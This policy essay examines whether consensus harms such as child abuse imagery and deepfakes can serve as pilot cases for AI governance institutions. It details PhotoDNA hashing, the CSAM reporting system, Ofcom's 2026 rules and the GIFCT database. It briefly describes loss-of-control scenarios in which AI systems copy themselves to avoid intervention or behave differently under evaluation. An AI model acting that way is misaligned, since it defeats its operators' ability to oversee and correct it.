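# Picking Unambiguous Harms as Pilot Cases for AI Governance Institutions

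## The proposal to begin with harms that everyone condemns

One strategy for building institutions to govern artificial intelligence (AI) is to start with an unambiguous harm, one that nearly everyone condemns. Its supporters want governments and companies to create the first rules, tests and reporting channels for that harm, and later use these tools on risks that people still argue about. Typical first cases are sexual images of children, sexual images of adults made or shared without their consent, and help with making biological weapons. Later targets include the risk that advanced AI systems escape human control.

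An *unambiguous harm*, also called a consensus harm, is one that nearly everyone agrees is wrong and that can be defined and recognised with little dispute. A *contested risk* is one where informed people disagree about whether it is wrong, what exactly it is, how likely it is or what to do about it. A *pilot case* is the first harm an institution handles, which its founders chose partly in the hope that the institution could go on to others. *Transfer* means using capacity built for one harm to address another.

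Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images, video or other records of the sexual abuse of children. Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images made or shared without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. *Uplift* is how much using an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using other available tools. Biological uplift is what a would-be attacker gains from a model beyond what textbooks and search engines provide. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot correct or stop them.

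### Disagreement about the larger risks

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who take extreme AI risks seriously, wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that there is no consensus about how such risks arise or how to manage them. Survey results also differ. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a study that coded thousands of researchers' written answers about their worries and found that existential risk was not in the top ten. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a Delphi study that questioned a panel of 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds. According to the study team's summary, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changes.

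Those two results conflict less than they seem to. One study recorded what worries researchers, while the other collected probability estimates. The Delphi panel's definition of "catastrophe" also includes a financial loss of $100 billion, which could happen without any deaths. But a legislator who wants to know whether experts expect disaster can find support for either answer.

Stix and Maas's *Bridging the Gap* (2021) looks for ways to act despite the split between people worried about present AI harms and people worried about distant ones. It traces the split partly to different tolerances for uncertainty and different views of what counts as evidence, such as whether failures in today's systems are good evidence about future ones. More discussion will not settle such questions soon, so the paper borrows a device from constitutional law, the *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which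 people agree on a policy without reconciling their reasons for it. It suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical need is urgent. The paper's standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It also cites the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, after the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic weapons had failed. These scientists stayed united around concrete policy goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

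A rule against CSAM in AI products fits this pattern. Someone who expects AI to end civilisation and someone who finds the idea ridiculous can both vote for it. But Stix and Maas acknowledged that such agreements have drawbacks. They can be brittle, because nobody has worked out their limits. They are stopgaps, and may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. A badly drafted agreement may also settle on a phrase like "responsible development" that commits nobody to anything. Brittleness matters most for a pilot case, because supporters' unstated reasons begin to matter when the agreement is extended.

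### What an institution is made of

The strategy assumes that institutions have reusable parts. Five of these make up *governance capacity*: an agreed definition of the harm, a way to detect or test for it, a body with the expertise to do so, legal power, and channels for sharing information and overseeing the people who hold it.

For CSAM, all five exist in some form. Criminal law supplies the definition and the power. Companies find copies of known images with *perceptual hashes*, short numerical fingerprints that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a file (Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best-known system). *Clearinghouses* collect reports or fingerprints from many companies and pass them on to others. They also employ specialists and connect the companies with the police. For dangerous abilities in AI models, a *capability threshold* replaces the definition of forbidden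 files, and testing replaces scanning. The threshold is a level of measured model ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues argue that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions, so governance work can help with several risks at once. This makes reuse plausible, but it may not always work. Two possible problems are lock-in and mission creep. *Lock-in* is an institution's tendency to keep the methods, definitions and supporters of its first case when another design would work better. *Mission creep* is the spread of its powers to new targets without fresh authorisation or safeguards suited to those targets.

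### The case its proponents make

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) makes a historical argument for starting with harms that everyone condemns. It argues that states almost never begin by negotiating a comprehensive regime for a new technology, but start with "narrow, practical risk reduction, and the architecture grows from there", as they did in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. The essay first ran on the Forbes website, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished it in July 2026 with a note that the views are not necessarily its own.

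The essay proposes modest instruments to address four AI risks: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with making biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. Governments would single out models that were trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and show abilities well beyond those of earlier systems, have them tested for dangerous capabilities before release, and require companies to report serious incidents within about 72 hours. The essay finds precursors of these measures in the United States, China, the European Union, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

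The essay introduces these as risks that nobody disputes, then calls the last of them, loss of control, the most debated and the hardest to define. It documents agreement that loss of control belongs on the agenda, which is much weaker than agreement about what it is. A second difficulty is that Sundeep Waslekar, president of the Strategic Foresight Group, whose report the essay draws on, wants the thresholds to serve only the four risks. A government that joins because the scheme is limited has not consented to its expansion.

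Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, reached a similar conclusion out of frustration with the international AI summits, whose agendas had grown so broad that participants talked past one another. He recommended specialised working groups on smaller problems "where consensus is easier to reach", as building blocks for a general framework. His examples, algorithmic fairness and the privacy of training data, are narrower problems, but people have disagreed about both for years.

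Campaigners make a different argument, about how to get the public to care at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children came close behind, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording hardly mattered. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly, and those about existential risk came last. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers that have no counterpart in their own lives, though they acknowledge they have not tested these explanations for AI.

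Forced choices of this kind rank the themes, but they do not show how many people would sign a petition, let alone whether a law would follow. The top-ranked theme, job loss, is also not a consensus harm, because economists disagree about how many jobs AI will destroy and voters disagree about what to do if it destroys many. People in focus groups worried about their jobs but tended to treat retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political question. Harm to children is a better candidate, but the stories that moved participants were about teenagers who died after conversations with chatbots, and it is much harder to establish whether a chatbot caused a death than whether a photograph shows abuse.

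Trippenbach and colleagues argue that outrage over chatbot-related suicides could produce mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection, which a regulator could also use against catastrophic risks. They compare this to environmental policy, where air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into one agenda, but they call the analogy a heuristic, not a prediction. They say the plan fails if legislators pass an age limit or a symbolic ban, the public calms down, and nobody builds anything further. So far, campaigns against particular AI harms have not merged by themselves. A 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence by a member of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that they had stayed scattered and local.

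Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* shows that near-unanimity about a harm does not guarantee agreement on a remedy. It cites polling in which 90% of the US public wanted Congress to prioritize protecting children from AI over the growth of the technology sector. Yet in California, an early draft of a child-safety bill, AB 1064, would have required developers to have their products audited for safety, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed even a weaker version, saying it might amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, worries in the same article about a patchwork of laws, each aimed at a different risk, and would rather include child safety in general transparency and auditing requirements.

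Leicht goes further in *AI & Child Safety*. He thinks age gates and child-only modes do not work, because children get round them or move to worse products. He also thinks passing them does further harm, because a developer that has complied can blame the child, the parents or the school for whatever happens next, and by then the political attention is gone. He is happy for the debate to start with child safety, but objects to ending it there and would use the attention to ask how highly persuasive systems should treat any user.

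### A campaign that said so openly

Some advocates have stated this strategy publicly. In the January 2024 TIME interview *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed outlawing deepfakes as a first step towards dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or outdo people across most tasks. He chose to start with deepfakes because nearly everyone could agree that they were bad. He wanted to hold liable everyone who develops, distributes or hosts a system that can make them, and cited the law on child sexual abuse material, which pursues producers, distributors and hosts as well as viewers.

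The supply chain connects the two problems. Miotti and Wasil (2024), writing for the campaign group ControlAI, describe one that begins with a small number of model developers and computing providers and extends to billions of people who could make a deepfake. A deepfake rule that binds those developers and providers covers many of the companies that a rule on catastrophic risk would have to cover. The policy instruments differ, however. For AGI, Leahy wanted an international cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Such a cap would need an inspectorate, and liability for fake images does little to build one.

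ControlAI campaigned on deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. Its *Campaign against Deepfakes* lists the results: 64 UK legislators who endorsed its policy, a supportive motion in the Scottish Parliament, draft bills for two countries, and a coalition mostly from outside the AI-risk field. Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* names the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and women's rights organisations among the backers. This is impressive coalition-building for seven months' work, but the list includes no enacted law.

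ControlAI then switched to its current plan of briefing legislators directly about extinction risk. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, written by the plan's originator in February 2026, describes the deepfakes campaign as one of several short-lived efforts that helped get the organisation funded. It says experts "were wrong" to warn that politicians could not hear about extinction and to recommend current issues instead, because in little more than a year ControlAI had briefed over 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign.

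This directly challenges Trippenbach and colleagues, who hold that mobilisation around everyday harms is necessary. The challenge is weaker than it looks, because briefing a legislator is a different task from moving the public, and a signature commits a legislator to little. One commenter counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112. Another called the deepfakes campaign misleading and suspected bad faith, guessing that its real purpose was to slow AI down. The originator denied that it had misled anyone. Leahy had stated the larger purpose in a national magazine, so it is hard to argue that it was concealed in that instance, but allies who joined to help victims of fake pornography may not have read his statement.

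### Five tests of "unambiguous"

Deepfakes are a difficult first case partly because the word covers too much. ControlAI defined them as AI-generated voices, images or videos that are made without consent and that a reasonable person would mistake for real. This includes fraud and misinformation as well as sexual images. *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain*, also from ControlAI, excludes satire, memes and parody. Under that wording, a sexual image with obvious signs of AI falls outside the ban, however much it humiliates the person in it, and a political impression may fall inside or outside depending on whether people consider it satire. The claim that "nearly everyone agrees it is bad" was much less true of these borderline cases than of the central examples.

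Whether a harm is unambiguous depends on five tests. Do people agree that the material or activity is wrong? Does one definition of it hold across countries? Can a reviewer judge a single item without knowing who made it or why? Is it free of legitimate uses? Do informed people agree on how likely the harm is? The scores below are judgements, and "yes" means that the harm is close to unambiguous on that test.

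| Harm | Agreed to be wrong | One definition across countries | Item can be judged on its face | No legitimate uses | Agreed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | Yes | Yes, for real children | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NCII | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Terrorist content | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Biological uplift | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | No | No | No |

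These harms differ least in how widely people agree that they are wrong. Hardly anyone defends CSAM or wants a machine that its operators cannot stop, and GCSP notes that almost no government disputes that biological uplift is wrong. Terrorist content scores lower because a group that one state calls terrorist may be another state's ally.

The harms differ more in how clearly they are defined. Countries largely agree about photographs of abused children but less about wholly synthetic images, on which courts and legislatures still disagree. Laws on NCII differ over what counts as intimate and whether the offender must intend harm. States have never agreed on a common definition of terrorism. Biological uplift has a clear definition in principle, but each developer or regulator must decide how much extra help is too much, and for whom. Loss of control has the loosest definition. Bengio and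 colleagues include systems that copy themselves across servers to avoid intervention, but also companies and armies that gradually hand over decisions to AI because their competitors are doing so. In the second case, no system has to defy anyone, at least at first. California's SB 53 nevertheless requires developers to report incidents involving loss of control, so a legislature can write the term into law before other countries agree on what it means.

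The methods an institution can use depend on whether a reviewer can judge a single item on its face. A trained analyst can usually recognise CSAM from the file alone, with exceptions such as older teenagers whose age is unclear. A nude photograph does not show whether the person in it consented, so action against NCII usually has to begin with that person. A killer's livestream is easy to recognise, but the same clip may also appear in a news broadcast. With biological uplift, there may be no single harmful item, since each of a model's answers can be harmless while the sequence is dangerous. Measuring uplift therefore means comparing people who have the model with people who do not. A single transcript of an AI system ignoring an instruction might reflect a bug, a badly built test or something worse. Bengio and colleagues add that advanced systems might behave differently under evaluation.

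The harm done by a mistaken restriction depends on the legitimate uses it blocks. Nobody has a good reason to hold CSAM outside police work and detection. NCII is nearly as clear a case, but some nonconsensual nude images are newsworthy, such as photographs of guards abusing naked prisoners. Historians and war-crimes investigators need terrorist footage. Vaccine researchers need much of the knowledge that someone planning a biological attack would want, and AI companies are selling the autonomy that could lead to loss of control.

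People can already count cases of the three kinds of content, so nobody needs to forecast whether they will occur. The likelihood of biological uplift is less certain. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, though they had not found that the models would. Loss of control is more uncertain still, because researchers disagree about how it would happen as well as how likely it is.

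By these scores, biological uplift is more like loss of control than like CSAM, which makes choosing a pilot case awkward. CSAM is the easiest harm to build an institution for, in large part because there is a file that an analyst can judge and that nobody legitimately needs. Loss of control involves no such file. A biological testing programme would be harder to set up and more contested, but its staff would meet more of the difficulties that come later.

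### What could carry over

At least three different things might transfer from pilot cases to later ones, and each needs separate evidence. Supporters of the strategy often treat them as a single thing when they speak of "building capacity."

Technique, such as a matching algorithm, a test protocol or an incident reporting form, is the most concrete thing that could transfer from a pilot case. It would have transferred if practitioners handled a second harm with the same method at a similar error rate, but not if the method needed rebuilding or kept running while its mistakes multiplied. Perceptual hashing is hard to transfer because it finds copies of files that somebody has already identified, and a new model's first dangerous act has no earlier copy to match. Incident reporting looks easier to transfer, because a 72-hour deadline works in much the same way for any incident.

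Organisation means the staff, budgets, routines and working relationships of a particular body. It has transferred if an existing clearinghouse or testing institute takes on a second harm faster or better than a new body would. If the institution has to hire a separate team with different expertise, little has transferred except its name. If the new work leaves too few resources for the old, the transfer has done damage. Growth alone does not show that organisation has transferred, because an institution may have grown because it received more money, and that money might have built something better suited.

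Political trust and authority are the hardest to observe. Authority is the easier of the two, because either the statute that created the body covers the new target or legislators must vote again. The best evidence of trust would be that supporters of the first measure also back the second, knowing what it is for. Defections would count against it, as would a public that stops paying attention once the first law passes, which Leicht expects with narrow fixes.

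Anyone could run a small test on ControlAI's two campaigns by comparing the 64 legislators who endorsed its policy on deepfakes with the 112 who later supported its campaign on superintelligence. A large overlap would be encouraging but not decisive. The commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* who counted members of parliament also looked up five of the signatories at random. One had given a speech on superintelligence. For the others, the commenter found either nothing on AI or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, or the climate effects of data centres. The commenter concluded that a fair number of members simply dislike AI. If so, the members who supported both campaigns would have supported the second even if the first had never taken place.

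## How PhotoDNA and the child abuse reporting system work

Companies, charities and police have run a shared system against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for long enough to show what a pilot case can do and where it has trouble. The system's central tool is PhotoDNA, perceptual hashing software that Microsoft built with the computer scientist Hany Farid and first used in 2009.

Farid (2019) described the industry's slow start in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In 2003, Attorney General John Ashcroft called technology executives together and asked them to propose a way of getting CSAM off their networks. By Farid's account, they had done nothing five years later, when Microsoft invited him to one of the industry's yearly meetings. Within another year, he and Microsoft's researchers had a working tool.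 Farid attributed the delay to companies' fear that if they could remove CSAM efficiently, they would have no defence for tolerating other abuses. He is a fierce critic of the industry and was guessing at other people's motives. If he guessed right, the companies resisted this pilot case because they expected someone to extend it to other abuses.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, quote the requirements that Microsoft, Farid and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse, set for the software in 2008. It had to process an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly label no more than one in 50 billion images as child pornography, correctly label at least 99% of abusive images, and avoid extracting or sharing any identifiable content. Farid later told Fairbrother (2021), in *Safeguarding Podcast*, that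 the criteria were set up to fail and aimed at the wrong problem. He and Microsoft took on the narrower job of recognising copies of photographs already identified as abusive. Writing for the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the UK's clearinghouse, Farid called this approach more limited but technically feasible, and said he had hoped it would be the first of a suite of tools.

### From picture to fingerprint

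An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when someone alters a single pixel of an image, so it finds only exact copies. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, explains in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) that perceptual hashes can pick out very similar images because two hashes can be close without being equal.

Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA in full. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely procedure from the creators' papers, a Microsoft presentation and other people's reconstructions:

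1. The software converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, which removes colour and fine detail.
2. It divides the small image into 36 blocks, in six rows of six. Each block is 6 pixels square and overlaps its neighbours by 2 pixels.
3. Within each block it measures how sharply the brightness changes. It keeps separate totals for increases and decreases, both across the block and down it, which gives four numbers between 0 and 255.
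4. It stores the numbers from all 36 blocks as one list of 144. That list is the hash.
5. To compare two images, it subtracts each number in one list from its counterpart in the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The result is the distance between the images.
6. If the distance is below a chosen cut-off, it reports a match.

A toy version with four numbers instead of 144 shows the comparison at work.

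| Image | Hash | Differences from the known image | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known abusive image | 40, 120, 200, 60 | none | 0 |
| The same image, shrunk and saved again | 43, 116, 205, 58 | 3, −4, 5, −2 | √54, about 7 |
| An unrelated image | 150, 30, 90, 180 | 110, −90, −110, 120 | √46,700, about 216 |

With a cut-off of 25, the altered copy matches and the unrelated image does not. Real distances are larger because the software adds up 144 squared differences. For example, two real hashes whose numbers all differ by 12.5 are 150 apart. A higher cut-off catches more altered copies but also wrongly matches more innocent pictures. Steinebach knows of no official cut-off, but suggests that one between 150 and 175 was a good compromise for the images he tested.

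The calculation is the same whatever the picture shows. Steinebach points out that the operator of such a system could search for any other content by replacing the list of hashes. The technique therefore extends easily to any harm that consists of copies of known files, whether or not anyone has agreed to extend it.

### How often it is wrong

Published estimates of PhotoDNA's false match rate differ by a factor of a hundred. *PhotoDNA*, a case study by the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, puts it at 1 in 10 billion. Farid told Congress to expect about 1 in 50 billion. Steinebach cites NCMEC's claim that the rate is less than 1 in a trillion and that PhotoDNA misses under 2% of copies, but suspects that the claim mixes test results with mathematical assumptions.

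Farid's figure is the most widely repeated. The European Commission cited it in 2023 and described it as based on testing, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it back to Farid and found no account of the method. The same number appears in the 2008 specification, so it seems that a requirement was later reported as a measurement.

Independent tests are much smaller. Steinebach compared 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses and found no false matches at cut-offs up to 200, but a false-match rate of 0.3% at 225. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. At a cut-off of 150 they found one false match and missed 24% of true copies; at 175 they found 32 false matches and missed 18%. Steinebach had recognised around 99% of copies after many ordinary changes, but he made the copies himself with standard settings, which may account for some of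 the gap. Neither test used CSAM. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold it for help but had received no positive answer when they submitted their paper, so they cannot be sure that results from posed celebrity portraits apply to CSAM.

The 200,000 photographs that produced one false match form about 20 billion pairs, so the rate per comparison is of the same order as Farid's figure of 1 in 50 billion. But a company compares each upload with an entire list. If 1 in 50 billion is the rate per comparison, and the list has 12.1 million entries, the number NCMEC now shares, an innocent upload would have roughly a 1 in 4,100 chance of matching something. A service with a billion uploads a day would then get about 240,000 false matches daily. If 1 in 50 billion is instead the rate per upload, as the wording of the 2008 specification implies, the same service would get one false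 match every 50 days. Farid did not specify which he meant in his testimony. Anyone quoting the figure to a legislature ought to say whether it is per comparison or per upload.

As a rough check from company records, Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals in 2024, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who stress that achieving this rate required human reviewers and an appeals process. The rate is probably a share of the items Meta acted on, so it cannot be compared with either of the other rates. Still, it suggests that PhotoDNA works best when people review its matches, and that a company that let the software close accounts on its own would close some wrongly.

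### The path of one image

Suppose someone uploads a known abuse photograph to a US social network. The company's software computes the photograph's hash and compares it with a list of hashes. If the list came from NCMEC, NCMEC's analysts reviewed the photograph at least three times before adding its hash. Using the list is voluntary, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 78 companies with access to it at the end of 2025.

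A federal statute, 18 USC 2258A, requires US companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it. The statute does not require them to look for it, and a company that never scans will have little to report. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports, but just over 300 sent any in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than three-quarters of the total. Some of the companies that sent none may host few pictures.

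NCMEC then sorts the report, using software that recognises files its analysts have labelled before. This spares the analysts from looking at the same abuse again and leaves them more time for new material. They label new files with the child's estimated age range and details such as violence, so that police can decide what to open first. NCMEC also tries to work out where the offence took place and refers the report to a police force there. Congress placed the duty to report on American companies, but 77% of reports in 2025 concerned users outside the United States, and NCMEC dealt with police in 170 countries and territories.

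Images on ordinary websites may instead go through a hotline. In the UK, the IWF assesses reports, seeks removal of images it confirms as child abuse material and adds their hashes to its own list. Elsewhere, a national hotline may do this work. INHOPE, an association of 57 hotlines in 52 countries, runs a shared database called ICCAM. A hotline that learns of an image hosted abroad can use ICCAM to alert the hotline in that country, which can then contact the hosting company and the police.

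The 2025 volumes were large:

| Body | Received or exchanged | Confirmed or passed on | Hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | 21.3 million reports; 61.8 million files from companies | 18.8 million reports referred to police | 12.1 million shared by the end of the year |
| IWF | 451,210 reports assessed | 311,610 confirmed | 317,101 added during the year |
| INHOPE | 4.78 million suspected records exchanged | 3.24 million confirmed illegal | not given |

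The IWF figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* and the hotline figures from INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025*. Each row measures something different, and the same image can be counted in all of them.

About three in ten of the reports that the IWF assessed, and of the records that INHOPE's members exchanged, were not confirmed as illegal material. So even for the harm that comes closest to unambiguous, someone has to check many items that turn out not to qualify. INHOPE adds that national laws differ on who counts as a child and what counts as CSAM.

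Rising totals do not show that abuse is rising. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its counts measure reporting, not how common the crime is. In 2025, INHOPE exchanged about four and a half times as many records as in 2024 (a 353% increase, not the 450% it advertises). Hotlines in Bulgaria processed 72% of the 2025 total, so much of the increase may reflect how that country's hotlines work.

NCMEC's figures contain a better example of the same effect. Reports of online enticement, in which an adult approaches a child over the internet for sex, rose by 158% to 1.4 million, and reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC credits much of the increase to the REPORT Act, which Congress passed in 2024 and which requires companies to report both offences as they already reported CSAM. This is a case of transfer, because within about a year the same companies were reporting two more kinds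 of crime through the same channel to the same clearinghouse. But the change required another vote in Congress, and both new offences were closely related to CSAM and also harmed children.

### Where reports pile up

The statute can require companies to send reports, but many of those reports are of little use. In 2025 NCMEC classed more than 4.5 million as "informational", meaning that the company had supplied too little for police to act on or that the image was a viral one already reported many times. More than 10% of industry reports lacked enough information to show where the offence happened. Amazon AI Services sent over 1.1 million reports of suspected CSAM found in AI training data, none with actionable information about an offender or victim. NCMEC publishes the names of the companies whose reports most often lack a location, and it says that reports from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI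 improved markedly in early 2026.

Duplicates add to the load. Companies submitted 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

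Hotlines have become slower at sending reports to police. In 2025 they sent 53% of web addresses to police within a day, down from 72% the year before, and the share that took more than a week rose from 4% to 23%. Removal took more than a week in 69% of cases. INHOPE thinks the delays probably come from the growing share of material on forums and from uncooperative hosts. Its members record these times by hand and give the task low priority, so the true delays may be shorter. Better detection at the start of the process would not shorten these delays and could lengthen them.

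### Material that nobody has seen before

PhotoDNA finds only known images, so it misses new ones, which are the most likely to show a child who is still being abused. Finding new images requires a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to estimate whether a picture shows abuse.

Because abuse is rare among uploads, a classifier can wrongly flag far more files than it correctly flags. Suppose a service receives a billion uploads, of which 10,000 are abusive. A classifier that finds 90% of the abusive uploads and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 9,000 correct flags and about a million false ones.

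| | Abusive | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 999,990 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 998,990,010 |
| All uploads | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |

The service flags about a million innocent pictures and 9,000 abusive ones, so fewer than one flagged picture in a hundred is abusive. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the flagged pictures from a single batch would take more than a thousand eight-hour shifts. For even half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 110,000.

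Farid made a version of this argument in 2019. Facebook had just demonstrated a system that could tell pictures of broccoli from pictures of marijuana with 91% accuracy, and he observed that at a billion uploads a day it could not moderate content by itself. Image classifiers have improved a lot since then, and the 0.1% error rate in the example is about 90 times lower than Facebook's 9%, but abuse images are so rare that false matches would still outnumber real ones.

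Where abuse is more common, a larger share of the same classifier's flags would be correct. On a service where one upload in a thousand is abusive, it would produce 900 true flags and 999 false ones from a million uploads, which a modest team could review. A regulator can therefore make a classifier much more useful by choosing carefully where companies must run it. Farid suggested using such tools for triage, to reduce how much human moderators have to view.

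### Ofcom's rules of November 2026

The UK is now trying to make both methods routine. In its *Statement* (2026) of 16 November, the regulator Ofcom recommended that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified CSAM images. It also recommended hash matching for CSAM on a wider range of services, and made clear that these include pornography sites where users share content. Ofcom also said services should ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual abuse content.

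A provider that follows all the relevant steps recommended in Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having complied with the law, according to a UK government memorandum on the codes. The steps are not mandatory in themselves, but a provider that uses another method has to show that it works just as well. This is much stricter than the American arrangement, in which a company may choose not to look for abuse material.

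The UK's new child safety rules would require detection of unseen material only in content that users share publicly on large platforms, excluding private messages, according to Martin (2026) in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. The measures would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

The rules also go beyond CSAM. Ofcom now recommends hash matching for terrorist content, for which companies already share hashes through the industry body GIFCT. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) put it more bluntly, announcing that platforms "will also have to" use the same technology on terrorist material. Six months earlier, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse had recommended hash matching for sexual images shared without consent.

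Classifiers have not spread as matching has. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed automated tools to detect fraud and illegal suicide content as well. It has since dropped the fraud requirement, Martin reported, because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in detection tools for CSAM images. It plans to consult in spring 2027 on technology for a broader range of harms. Within six months, then, the UK extended matching to two more harms but held back on classifying new material. Matching also involves hard decisions, but people make them earlier, when they choose what goes on the list.

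### The Wikipedia error

One such decision by the IWF had large consequences in December 2008. Besides hashes, the IWF keeps a list of web addresses that British internet providers block, and it added a Wikipedia article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions. The album's original cover shows a naked girl, and the record had been on open sale for decades.

Several of the largest providers enforced the list by sending all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few filtering servers. Readers lost access to the article, including its text. The filtering also made a large part of the British public appear to visit from a handful of addresses, so Wikipedia's administrators could no longer tell a vandal from the provider's other customers. When they blocked those addresses, many people in the UK could not edit without an account. The IWF reversed its decision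 after four days.

The IWF's reasons for backing down matter more than the outage. It still considered the image potentially illegal, but relented because the image was old and widely available. The analysts had judged the picture by its content alone, as the system requires, but the right answer depended on context. They had also listed the whole article when they objected to only one picture in it, and the providers' filtering turned that choice into a nationwide fault.

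Few people outside the IWF could have spotted the mistake in advance, since publishing a list of addresses that lead to CSAM would help people find it. Hash lists have the same weakness, and Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* lists the need to trust databases that outsiders may find difficult to scrutinise as a limitation of the method. People notice within hours when an encyclopedia with millions of readers is wrongly blocked, but the owner of a wrongly listed photograph may never learn why platforms keep removing it.

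### Why it worked for this harm

The law on CSAM was already settled when Farid and Microsoft began work on PhotoDNA in 2008. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court had allowed states to ban the distribution of CSAM, and Farid credits that ruling, together with police work, with bringing the trade close to a "solved problem" by the mid-1990s. Farid and Microsoft therefore had a definition with legal power behind it, and nobody had to argue over whether companies should remove these images. Anyone who hopes to copy their success with a harm that legislators have not yet defined will have to establish both the definition and the legal power to enforce it.

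Analysts can decide most cases from the file alone, so NCMEC can record their decision as a hash that dozens of companies can reuse without viewing the picture themselves. *Virgin Killer* was an exception, but such cases have been rare enough for the system to handle.

The companies act on lists they did not compile, which they would probably not do if they doubted the compilers. NCMEC and the IWF are nonprofits that specialise in this harm and work closely with the state. The US Department of Justice supports the CyberTipline, and Ofcom (2026) announced an agreement in January on how the IWF can assist it. The IWF knows the subject better than almost anyone, but it also has a stake in the method, because under the November rules, which it says its evidence helped shape, more companies will need hash lists like its own.

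Repetition helped at least as much as any of these. More than half of the images that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025 were duplicates, as were nearly three-quarters of the videos. Offenders share the same files for years, so an analyst's careful judgement of one file can be reused thousands of times. That advantage is lost when an offender uses AI to make a new image each time, even though the law is just as settled and the analysts are just as skilled.

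## From child abuse images to terrorist content: the GIFCT database

Supporters of terrorist groups keep reposting the same propaganda videos on different sites, so a hash list ought to catch them much as it catches CSAM. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit that technology companies founded and fund, runs a shared database on this principle.

Hany Farid, PhotoDNA's co-creator, suggested the idea. Jillian York, who writes about free speech online, reports in *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error, causing real-world harm* (2022) that companies showed little interest at first. They were still reluctant in 2016 because "terrorist" has no agreed definition. York points out that the American, European and UN lists of terrorist organisations differ substantially and that governments have long used the word against their opponents. Companies could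 point to the criminal law when they removed CSAM, but to remove terrorist content they first had to decide whose list to follow.

Pressure from governments overcame companies' reluctance, as Fink and Saltman (2025), both GIFCT executives, recount in *Fighting Terror with Tech*. By December 2015 the jihadist group ISIS had attracted an estimated 30,000 fighters from more than 85 countries, and it was recruiting openly on Twitter, Facebook and Tumblr. That month the European Commission launched the EU Internet Forum, which pressed companies to make terrorist material harder to find. The UN and the G7 also pressed them. During coffee breaks at these meetings, company representatives compared notes and realised that none of them could follow a recruiter who met someone on a large platform and then moved the conversation to a small one.

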